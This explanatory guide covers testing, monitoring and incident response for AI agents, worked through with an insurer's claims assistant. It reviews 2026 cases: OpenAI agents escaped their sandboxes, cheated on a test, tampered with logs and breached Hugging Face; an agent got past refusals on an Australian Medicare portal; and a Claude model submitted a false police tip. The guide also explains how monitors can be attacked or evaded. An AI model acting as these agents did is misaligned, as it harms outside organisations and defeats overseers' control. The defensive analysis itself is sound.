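Real use differs from any test, which is the strongest reason to doubt pre-release tests. Claimants will send documents that the insurer's testers never imagined, and an agent with memory may behave differently after accumulating notes for a year. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that agents' unpredictability makes it difficult to assess the risks fully before deployment, and warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

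Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Anthropic found problems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from a single scenario, so a tester who left out that scenario could have missed those four in any number of runs. Even if the problems had occurred at random, a test of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of finding none.

OpenAI tested Astra with decoy targets, modelled on a July 2026 incident in which the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate how rare such attempts might be. OpenAI kept automatic monitoring for the released model.

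These problems affect tests of the model's behaviour more than tests of its permissions. A gateway that correctly refuses $500.01 will refuse it whether or not the model behaves differently under test. Permission tests can still miss a connection that nobody listed, or a setting that someone changes later.

The October practices respond by telling operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An operator who expects this won't rely on one barrier. As with two-person control, a second barrier adds little if both depend on the same false assumption. In the Anthropic tests, for example, the prompt and the testers' plans both assumed there was no internet connection.

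Defenders can use AI models to look for such mistakes first. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found misconfigurations in its own cloud systems this way during a short exercise. The methods that required more human work gave more conclusive results, so the models did not replace skilled testers. The October practices recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI systems only where any actions they take outside the task could not harm critical systems.

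### Checking the controls again before a restart

A control that worked before an incident may not work after it. Someone may have disabled an alarm during the investigation, or an agent may have left code that reopens its access. The October practices therefore recommend rebuilding the system from verified copies of the model, its software and its tool settings. Before restarting it, operators should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, shutdown mechanism and permissions all work.

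Operators should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. If the insurer's assistant paid a false invoice, the insurer can submit the same invoice in the test environment and check that the payment fails, the log records the refusal and someone receives the alarm. The insurer should then try slightly different invoices, because a rule that blocks only the original account number would pass the replay.

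Before these practices existed, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back a large training run until 28 August, when it said new safety and security requirements were in place, and kept some smaller experiments on hold after that. OpenAI set those requirements and judged whether it had met them, which is a weaker check than the outside assessment the agencies recommend.

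An insurer should repeat its tests after ordinary changes too, because a vendor's update may add a tool and a new payment system may apply a limit differently. Rerunning the 90 permission tests takes little work once they are automated, and the person responsible for the release can keep the previous version in use until the new one passes.

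## How monitoring is set up

Tests before release cover the situations that someone thought of. After release, the insurer depends on monitoring to find the rest, and the insurer can recognise a problem only if it has decided what the assistant and its users are supposed to be doing.

### From an expected scope to a response

The insurer first writes down each principal's expected scope, which is usually narrower than its permissions. A handler's role lets her read every claim file, but her job involves reading about 12 an hour, nearly all from her own department. The assistant should read claims only while it works for a signed-in handler. In their October 2026 practices, NIST, the NSA and CISA also ask operators to define each agent's intended boundary and scope of action, according to the National Law Review. Because an agent's goals can drift during a long task, the Australian Signals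 Directorate and its partners recommend comparing the agent's current objectives with an approved version before it acts on them.

Next, the insurer collects events from the gateways, the payment system and the sign-in system in one place. Suppose the assistant, acting for handler 140, read 85 claim files between 6 and 7 p.m. on a Thursday. Monitoring software compares this activity with the insurer's rules and with a baseline, a record of normal behaviour. No rule forbids reading 85 files, but that is about seven times the normal rate, and half the files belong to another department.

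The software then gives the session a score. A simple method is to add points for each suspicious fact:

| Observation | Points |
|---|---|
| Far more files than the role's baseline | 40 |
| Many files from another department | 25 |
| Outside her normal shift | 15 |
| Total | 80 |

If the threshold for an alarm is 60, this session raises one. A lower threshold would catch more misuse but also flag more harmless work. The points are guesses at first, and the insurer can adjust them as it learns which alarms were justified.

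In triage, an analyst decides which alarms to examine first and what each one probably means. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prioritize cases where a safeguard was triggered or a human reviewer refused an action. Here the analyst learns that handler 140 was covering for a sick colleague in the home insurance department, so the analyst only needs to close the alarm.

The last step is to revise the detector, preferably by giving the software the staff rota so that covering for a colleague no longer adds points. If the insurer instead raised the threshold to 90, a thief with a handler's password could read 85 files without raising an alarm.

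### Unusual, unauthorised and malicious

Behaviour is unusual if it differs from the normal pattern, unauthorised if the principal had no right to do it, and malicious if someone intended harm. Any of the three can occur without the others.

On the Monday after a hailstorm, an insurer's claims handlers open four times as many motor claims as on a normal Monday. This is unusual, but it is what the insurer wants them to do.

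Handlers routinely give a colleague their password when they go on holiday so that claimants don't have to wait. The colleague isn't authorised to use the account, but she means well, and everyone in the office shares passwords this way.

A handler knowingly approves a $400 payment on a claim that her cousin invented. The amount is within her limit, and the claim looks like the thirty others she handled that week.

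Monitoring software can compare behaviour with a baseline or a rule, but it can't observe intent. An analyst usually has to establish intent by talking to people and checking facts outside the system, such as whether the cousin's car was ever damaged. The insurer should word its alarms as descriptions ("85 files in an hour"), not accusations ("data theft"), because most of the people flagged will be innocent.

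With an AI agent, intent matters less, because the insurer has to stop harmful actions whether or not anyone meant harm.

### What each kind of detector finds

**Fixed rules** describe suspicious behaviour in advance, such as three refused payments in ten minutes. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calls this signature detection. It finds known kinds of misuse quickly, and an analyst can see at once why a rule raised an alarm. But it misses behaviour that nobody described. The paper reviews a test of such detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors. A more general rule catches more variations of an attack but raises more false alarms.

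**Statistical baselines** find departures from normal behaviour, including kinds of misuse that nobody anticipated. Suppose handlers read 12 files an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The insurer might flag anyone who reads more than three standard deviations above the average:

12 + 3 × 4 = 24 files an hour

If the counts followed a normal distribution, about 0.13% of hours would exceed this limit by chance. With 200 handlers working eight hours each, that is about two false alarms a day. The real number would probably be higher, because events like hailstorms make high counts more common than they would be in a normal distribution.

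Each role needs its own baseline. Supervisors may read files from every department, and if they shared a baseline with handlers, a handler who did the same would look normal. A role's baseline can also be used for new employees, who have no history of their own.

Baselines don't catch misuse that resembles ordinary work, like the $400 fraud. Axelsson also warns that an attacker might gradually teach a self-learning system to treat illegitimate activity as normal, so the insurer should keep an older, reviewed baseline for comparison. An AI agent's normal behaviour may also change suddenly when its vendor updates the model, and the insurer must then decide whether the new pattern is acceptable before adopting it as the baseline.

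**Classifiers** are models that assign a label or score to text. Unlike the permission system, a classifier run on prompts and answers can distinguish between a request to summarise a medical report and a request for the claimants least likely to complain. It may miss a harmful request split into several innocent-looking questions, or flag a handler who asks about fraud because she is investigating it.

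The text can also affect the classifier. The National Law Review reports that, under the October practices, operators should assume the output they monitor may contain attacks on the monitor. The insurer can limit the damage by giving the classifier no tools and accepting only a score from it.

A person or a language model can **review whole action sequences** for harm that builds up over many steps, such as forty mistaken $400 payments that are each within the handler's limit. The reviewer can also compare an agent's stated intentions with its actions, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. The reviewer can't see actions that the system failed to record, and may find the problem only after most of the payments have gone out.

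Reviewing more often shortens the delay before a harmful step is reviewed, but it takes more work. If a monitoring model rereads the whole sequence after each of 500 steps, it reads 125,250 steps in total. If it does so every 25 steps, it reads 5,250, but up to 24 steps may follow a harmful one before the next review.

**Decoys**, or canaries, are files or credentials that no legitimate task uses. The insurer could add files for invented claimants to its database, or leave a false payment key on a server, and raise an alarm if anyone uses them. The October practices recommend canaries to detect agents that have gained access outside their intended boundaries.

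Decoys cause very few false alarms, but they detect only someone who happens to touch them. Suppose 50 of the insurer's 100,000 claim files are decoys. A thief who copies 2,000 files at random has about a 63% chance of copying at least one decoy:

1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An insurer can add decoy files for invented claimants and set an alarm to go off when one is opened. An employee who opens only her neighbour's file will not trigger it. The insurer also has to exempt backup programs from the alarm, because they read every file, and keep the decoys out of the AI assistant's search index. Otherwise an ordinary question about back injuries might retrieve a decoy and set off the alarm.

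### How OpenAI monitors a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes sequence monitoring in use. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, then paused access after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed.

Many existing safety controls for AI assistants checked actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and prompting the user to approve sensitive ones. In some of OpenAI's cases, each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result. The controls lacked a check on what the whole sequence of actions was leading to.

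OpenAI built a monitor that reads a session as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's computers and tried to reach those of other employees, without a good reason for either. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards interrupt users more than necessary, and has since tuned it to interrupt them less.

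On 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI said it had not observed any serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but OpenAI is less likely to observe circumvention that the monitor misses, and it published no detection rate, false positive rate or number of replays. The replays also did not always reproduce the original behaviour. OpenAI had meanwhile trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, which may explain as much of the improvement as the monitor does.

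Sending the alert to the user makes sense when the model has exceeded her instructions, because she knows what she asked for. It works badly if she is misusing the model. The insurer should also send a copy to an analyst and let only the analyst dismiss the alert.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. People tend to overlook this because they consider the detector's accuracy but forget how rare malicious sessions are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied the argument to intrusion detection in 2000, and it applies equally to AI systems.

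Suppose a large AI service has 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious sessions and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The number of alarms each day is then:

true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 9.9 of about 1,010 alarms are real, or about 1%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any set of rates, where M means that a session is malicious and A means that it raises an alarm:

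P(M | A) = P(M) P(A | M) / [P(M) P(A | M) + P(not M) P(A | not M)]

Improving the detection rate hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught all 10 malicious sessions would still produce about 1,000 false alarms, so the share would stay at about 1%. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 9%.

Axelsson's example is a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher. Those detectors are long obsolete, but the calculation doesn't depend on any particular product. Axelsson describes his estimates of how often intrusions occur as subjective.

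If each alarm takes ten minutes to examine, 1,010 alarms a day take about 168 hours, which is a full day's work for 21 analysts. A smaller organisation with the same rates would have fewer alarms but the same proportion of false ones. For example, an insurer with 5,000 sessions a day would get about five false alarms a day and one malicious session every 20 days. One analyst could easily examine them all, but she would see about a hundred false alarms for each real one.

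Axelsson expected that an operator in this position would learn to ignore every alarm, even with enough time to investigate them. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of power station and factory operators suggested that most would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. US State Department analysts investigated the alerts that revealed the 2023 email theft even though the rule that triggered them had raised false alarms before, but an organisation can't count on its analysts being that persistent.

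### Adding a second check

A second detector can examine only the sessions that the first flags. Suppose it catches 90% of malicious sessions, has a 1% false positive rate, and errs independently of the first.

| | Malicious sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Both checks | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |

The analysts now have about 19 alarms a day, which take a little over three hours to examine. But the service misses about one malicious session a day, compared with one every ten days if it used the first check alone.

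This result assumes that the two checks make independent errors, so that the second wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless sessions the first wrongly flagged. But those sessions are the most likely to look suspicious to any detector. If handler 140's 85 files raised an alarm because they were unusual, a second detector that also looks for unusual behaviour will probably flag them too. If the second check wrongly flags 30% of these sessions, 300 false alarms remain and about 3% of the remaining alarms are real.

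Two detectors can fail together if they read the same incomplete log, were trained on the same examples or run on closely related models. The October practices recommend cross-checking important facts after an incident with human verification and models from outside the original model's family. A second check also works better if it uses different evidence. For example, after a classifier flags a payment request, the insurer could telephone the claimant or check whether the bank account is new.

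The insurer can measure the problem by testing the second detector on harmless sessions that the first has flagged. The second detector's error rate on ordinary sessions would make the combination look better than it is.

Waiting before responding to an alarm can also provide a second check. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm costs too much, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes "waiting-time policies." The insurer might watch an account after a single minor alarm and suspend it only if another alarm soon follows. This suits slow misuse, such as snooping, better than a single large theft.

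### Matching the response to the alarm

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a small response. Suppose that pausing a session costs *C* if the alarm is false and prevents harm worth *H* if it is real. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, a pause is worthwhile when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a false pause wastes $5 of a handler's time, the insurer should pause the session when the possible harm exceeds $495 for a *p* of 1%, or about $6 for a *p* of 47%. Shutting down the whole assistant costs far more, so it requires much stronger evidence or much greater possible harm.

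The insurer might use five levels of response.

| Response | Effect | Who can order it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The assistant continues while an analyst looks | Monitoring software | – |
| Pause | One session stops and keeps its place | Software, the handler or the analyst | The analyst |
| Cut permissions | The assistant can draft letters but not make payments | Software or the analyst | The head of security |
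| Revoke credentials | The assistant can't sign in to other systems | The analyst or the engineer on call | The head of security |
| Shut down | Every session stops | The engineer on call | The person who approved the release |

Stopping the assistant should be easier than restarting it, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. Nobody should be able to dismiss an alarm about their own behaviour, and the assistant should not decide which of its actions need approval. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026) includes a matrix for assigning such responsibilities in a security operations centre, the team that handles an organisation's alarms.

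Some responses have to be automatic. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. If an agent makes a payment every 15 seconds and an analyst takes six minutes to read an alert, 24 payments go out before the analyst finishes reading. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The October practices go further by automatically shutting down the affected run and pausing similar agents, which may have the same fault.

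Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns in its guidance that an organisation may suspend far more than it needs to if it can't tell how far an incident has spread. If the insurer's log shows that a false invoice affected only one claim, the insurer can pause that claim, whereas without the log it might have to stop all payments.

A pause also preserves evidence, such as the agent's memory, that a shutdown might destroy. Under the October practices, operators should keep the model and its environment as far as an investigation requires. The insurer should therefore copy this material before it rebuilds anything, unless waiting would let the harm continue.

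A vendor may not be able to revoke every credential its agent uses. Mitiga's chief operating officer points out in TechRadar that, under the October practices, a laboratory should revoke the credentials it controls. If the insurer issued the payment key, only the insurer can cancel it. The insurer then has to look for anything the agent left behind, such as a new connected application that still has access.

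Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an instruction to stop is of little use if the agent can still use its tools. It recommends drills with several agents working together, because stopping one agent doesn't necessarily stop the agents it has given work to.

### When the monitor fails

A monitor raises no alarms when it has nothing to report or when it has stopped working. To tell these cases apart, the insurer can have the monitor send a signal to the gateway every minute. If three signals in a row fail to arrive, the gateway blocks payments and alerts the engineer on call. The Vanguard USA reports that the October practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering.

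Blocking everything when the monitor fails would stop the whole service each time. The insurer can instead hold payments and let the assistant keep drafting letters, which a handler reads before sending. The engineer will be under pressure to restore payments without the monitor, so the insurer should decide in advance who may allow that and for how long.

Some failures don't stop the signal. For example, one gateway may stop sending events to the monitor, or a software update may make the monitor's classifier less sensitive. Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions will rarely reveal these failures. In the example with two checks, about one malicious session goes undetected each day among a million sessions. An analyst who read 1,000 unflagged sessions every day would find one about every two and a half years.

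The insurer can get evidence faster by repeating the alarm tests from before the release. It could run 20 harmless imitations of misuse each day and count the alarms. If it normally gets 18 alarms and one day gets nine, something has probably changed. The tests cover only the kinds of misuse that someone thought to imitate, so a good result is little evidence that the alarms would catch new kinds.

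The assistant must have no access to the monitor or its settings. The same applies to any administrator whose work the monitor covers, since she could hide her own activity by raising the alarm threshold.

### Where to watch

Security specialists disagree about which systems to monitor most closely. The October 2026 practices cover the model, its software, its host and the network, but not identity systems. Mitiga's chief operating officer recommends using identity, cloud and data system logs to build a baseline of each agent's normal behavior, and raising an alert when the agent deviates from it.

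His main argument is that a company that rents an agent has the logs of its own systems, but not the vendor's record of the agent's steps. The vendor may know that the agent asked to delete a folder, but only the company can see what the deletion did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that an agent's tools may operate outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors.

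According to ExecutiveGov, the report of NIST's May workshop warns that traditional monitoring of networks, individual computers and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. It prioritises recording activity in the "reasoning layer", the information an AI system produces as it works out what to do.

Identity logs and records of the model's activity reveal different incidents. If the assistant sends a $420 payment to the wrong account because of a false invoice, the identity log shows the correct agent using a valid credential for a permitted operation. The evidence of the trick is in the text the model read. If a thief copies the assistant's credential and uses it from another computer, the model's records show nothing, but the identity log shows a sign-in from an unknown address.

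Mitiga is a security vendor with a commercial reason to emphasise what the practices leave to customers, but its point about access to evidence is sound. The disagreement is also smaller than the article suggests. The practices mainly address laboratories, which can inspect their own models, and according to ExecutiveGov they refer readers to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. Workshop participants also wanted better control of the accounts and credentials that agents use.

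There is little evidence about which layer gives the best results. For its report on monitoring deployed AI systems, NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods. An insurer that rents its assistant can start with the records it already controls from its sign-in system, gateways and payment system. Next, before signing the contract, it can ask the vendor for the prompts, retrieved text and tool calls that would let an analyst recognise a prompt injection.

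## What breach surveys and the 2026 incidents show

An insurer choosing between narrower permissions and another analyst can't tell from published figures how many incidents each would prevent, mostly because the figures describe organisations that have already had an incident.

### IBM's figure on access controls

IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, have studied data breaches for 21 years. Their 2026 study covers 602 organisations that had suffered a breach, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that the study relies on interviews and spans 16 countries and 17 industries.

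IBM (2026) announced in July that more than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. In *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches*, Joos (2026) reports that 92% of firms with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for their AI systems. If the 20% refers to all 602 organisations, the 92% is a share of about 120 firms, and about ten of them had adequate controls.

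IBM also reports that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, for example to impersonate someone. An insurer with no AI system of its own can suffer such a breach, so the figure has little to do with permissions for AI systems.

To judge whether the 92% is strong evidence for access control, we also need to know what share of firms without an AI breach lacked the same controls. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms have an AI breach, and 184 of those 200 (92%) lack the controls. The table shows three possibilities for the other 800.

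| Unaffected firms that lack controls | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 5% |
| 92% | 20% | 20% |
| 97% | 19% | 40% |

In the first row, firms with controls have far fewer breaches. In the second, the controls make no difference, and in the third, firms with controls have breaches twice as often. All three are consistent with IBM's 92%. A sample of only breached organisations can't show which row is closest to the truth.

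IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* found that 63% of 600 organisations had no policies for governing AI. This figure can't replace the missing one on access controls, because a firm can easily have policies that instruct staff without having controls that block requests, or the reverse.

Even if the first row were correct, the controls might not be the cause of the lower breach rate. Firms that restrict their AI systems carefully probably also have larger security teams, fix software flaws sooner and connect fewer systems to their AI, and any of these could explain the difference. Firms with good controls may also keep better logs and so discover more of their breaches, which would make the controls look less effective than they are.

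In the 2025 report, 97% of firms with an AI-related incident "say they lacked" proper AI access controls, so the figure also relies on firms' own judgement after an incident. A manager who has just had a breach has good reason to call the controls inadequate, even if she would have called them adequate a month earlier. The fall from 97% to 92% is also weak evidence of progress, because chance alone could move a result based on about 120 firms by five percentage points in either direction.

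Intruders got into about one in five affected companies through a programming interface, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service. Joos adds that it made almost no difference whether the company used an open-source or a proprietary model. This fits the thefts through Drift's stolen tokens, where the fault also lay in a connection to the AI tool.

### Two surveys about AI agents

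The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation for security professionals, reported in April that 65% of enterprises had experienced an incident related to AI agents in the past year. According to The Paypers, Token Security commissioned the survey, which polled 418 IT and security professionals online in January. Of the organisations with incidents, 61% reported exposed data, 43% disrupted operations and 35% financial losses. So roughly 40% of all the respondents' organisations had data exposed in such an incident.

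Five days earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance had published a different result in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). In that survey, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. Zenity, which sells security software for AI, commissioned the survey.

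The sampling error for a survey of 418 people is about five percentage points in either direction, so it probably doesn't explain an 18-point gap. The surveys may have attracted different people or used different definitions. For example, a respondent might count an agent deleting the wrong spreadsheet as an "agent-related incident" but not as a "security incident". Both sponsors have a commercial interest in high figures, though this doesn't make the answers false.

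In the first survey, 82% of respondents' organisations had agents they hadn't known about. If that is right, many respondents were counting incidents without a complete list of the agents that might have caused them, so the real share could be higher than 65%. Both surveys suggest that incidents are common, but neither measures how many incidents a particular control prevents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

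Individual cases can at least show which control was missing. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. OpenAI says the main driver of the incident was an internal research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated. According to the blogger Philipp Dubach, the agents had no direct internet access at first, but a shared service for software packages gave them an unintended route outside. The agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's internal systems.

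Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the records. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives METR's totals as more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that took part in the attack.

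The records also changed the explanation of why the agents did it. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. In August, METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's logs alone could hardly have settled this, because the same file reads fit both explanations. But the investigators could also read the agents' messages to one another, which are probably better evidence than an explanation an agent gives afterwards, because other agents acted on them at the time.

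Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The earliest action it recovered dates from 9 July, the agents entered its live systems on 11 July, and it cut off their access on 13 July. The daily totals in its report add up to 17,613 actions. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days after the disclosure.

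OpenAI had earlier chances to notice that its isolation was failing. Its technical report lists unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage in early July after agents compromised the shared package service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The following judgements about controls are inferences. Network rules that blocked the package service from contacting unlisted destinations would probably have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face. Repairing known flaws in the service would not have been enough, because OpenAI reports that the agents used a previously unknown one. Giving each sandbox its own read-only copy of the packages would have removed that shared channel between agents.

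Messages between sandboxes should never have occurred, so an alarm on them could have stopped the activity in May. Treating the July outage as a possible security incident, not just a fault, might have stopped the activity days before the attack. Monitoring at Hugging Face limited the intrusion into its live systems to about two days.

Willison (2026) quotes the chief technology officer of Modal, which rents out computing power, as saying that one of its customers had left a service open to anyone on the internet and that the agent used it. Requiring authentication, such as a password or key, would have removed one place where the agents could run programs, though they might have found another.

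The later investigation was possible because Hugging Face's logs recorded the actions on its systems and OpenAI's transcripts recorded the agents' reasoning and messages. METR considered its own investigation to be brief. According to The Decoder, METR says thorough investigators also need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data.

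### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent, as an internal test, to find information online about public spending on medicines.

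The agent had access to the open internet and, like any member of the public, permission to read the portal's published statistics. After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent reached non-public files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. This suggests that the software behind the public pages could write to places that a visitor had no reason to change.

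The consequences appear to have been small. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* also reports that agents' visits to three other government websites came under suspicion, but that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said those visits appeared to be entirely normal.

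No one in the Australian government noticed the activity. OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at a public address for reporting security flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says staff checked this inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They informed the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

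OpenAI told ITPro it had needed the time between discovery and notification to validate and investigate the facts. It later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the choice of a public mailbox. The agency itself took 12 days to ask for details. That delay received less attention, though Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also show delays in Canberra.

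Either side could probably have prevented the access, although this too is an inference. OpenAI could have limited the agent to a tool that only retrieves published pages. The portal's operator could have kept non-public files off the server that handles public requests. The government now plans to move the data to a newer platform.

Monitoring refusals could also have shortened the delay. Albanese said that blocks had told the agent "no". If OpenAI had monitored for refusals followed by access to the same site, it might have found the problem that day. A portal rule that flagged repeated refusals might also have exposed the problem that day, if someone had been there to read the alert. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why its systems failed to detect the breach.

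The discovery was possible because OpenAI had kept its records of the test. If the company had deleted them after 30 days, its August review would probably have found nothing, and Services Australia might never have learned of the access.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic was testing the model with example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street mentioned on the page, although the page described no suspect.

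The police department's system treated the tip as spam, so it never reached the staff who examine tips. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the department on 7 October. The reported 72-day delay is the time between the tip and Anthropic's discovery.

Anthropic's account, as described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, agrees with the department's on what the model did but interprets it more charitably. Anthropic says that, judging from the transcript, the model seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though further analysis may change this view. The department objected that the tip presented invented information as if it came from someone with knowledge of a homicide. Both can be right,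 because a false tip can waste detectives' time even if the model didn't mean to deceive anyone.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Adding that prohibition might not have been enough. In another test, Anthropic asked the same model to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it.

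These cases suggest that the tests should have run without permission to send anything to a live website. The model could then have completed a practice form, and any attempt to use the real one would have failed. Anthropic has since moved some tests offline and restricted its tool for retrieving web pages, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. It has also built software to detect and block such behaviour.

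Anthropic had the evidence from the first day, because the transcript recorded the tip. A rule that flagged every form submitted outside the test environment would probably have found it within minutes. Anthropic began reviewing test transcripts in July but didn't reach this one until late September. It later used the transcript to establish which model had written the tip and what its instructions had been.

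### How long discovery and notification took

The delays in the three cases had different causes.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known action | 9 July | 18 June | 18 July |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Days until discovery | At most 4 | 54 | 72 |
| Days from discovery until the affected organisation could learn whose model it was | About 8 | 30 | 9 |
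| Total days | About 12 | 84 | 81 |

The delay was shortest in the incident that the affected organisation discovered itself. This doesn't prove that Hugging Face had better monitoring than the Australian government or the police, because thousands of actions over several days are much easier to notice than a single form or a brief visit to a statistics portal.

Most of the delay in the police tip came before anyone at Anthropic read the transcript. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited another 30 days after finding the activity. Checking the facts takes time, and a false warning could send an agency looking for an intrusion that never happened. But a short preliminary notice would let the agency save its own records while the developer investigates further.

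Suppose the portal deleted its logs after 60 days. The entries from 18 June would have been gone by 17 August, six days after OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August. When the email arrived on 10 September, the agency would have had only OpenAI's version of events. The 60-day figure is hypothetical, but any retention period between 54 and 84 days would have had the same result.

On 9 October, Trump administration officials said they were requiring AI companies to address security incidents involving their models and notify those affected (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Such a requirement can speed up notification once a company discovers an incident, but companies can't report incidents they haven't found.

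### Incidents that leave no record

Organisations can count only the incidents they discover, and discovering one usually requires someone to read a record of it. This selection effect can make a careful organisation look worse than a careless one. For example, an insurer that had 10 incidents a year and discovered 90% of them would report nine, while one that had 20 and discovered 10% would report two.

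Surveys have the same problem. An organisation that doesn't log its agents' actions may honestly answer that it had no incidents. If such organisations also tend to lack access controls, the controls could appear to cause incidents in a survey, when organisations with controls are simply better at finding incidents.

The 2026 cases come from companies that kept detailed transcripts and later searched them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search for models that had reached the open internet. A company that deleted its transcripts after a month could not have found older incidents this way, so its public record would have shown fewer of them.

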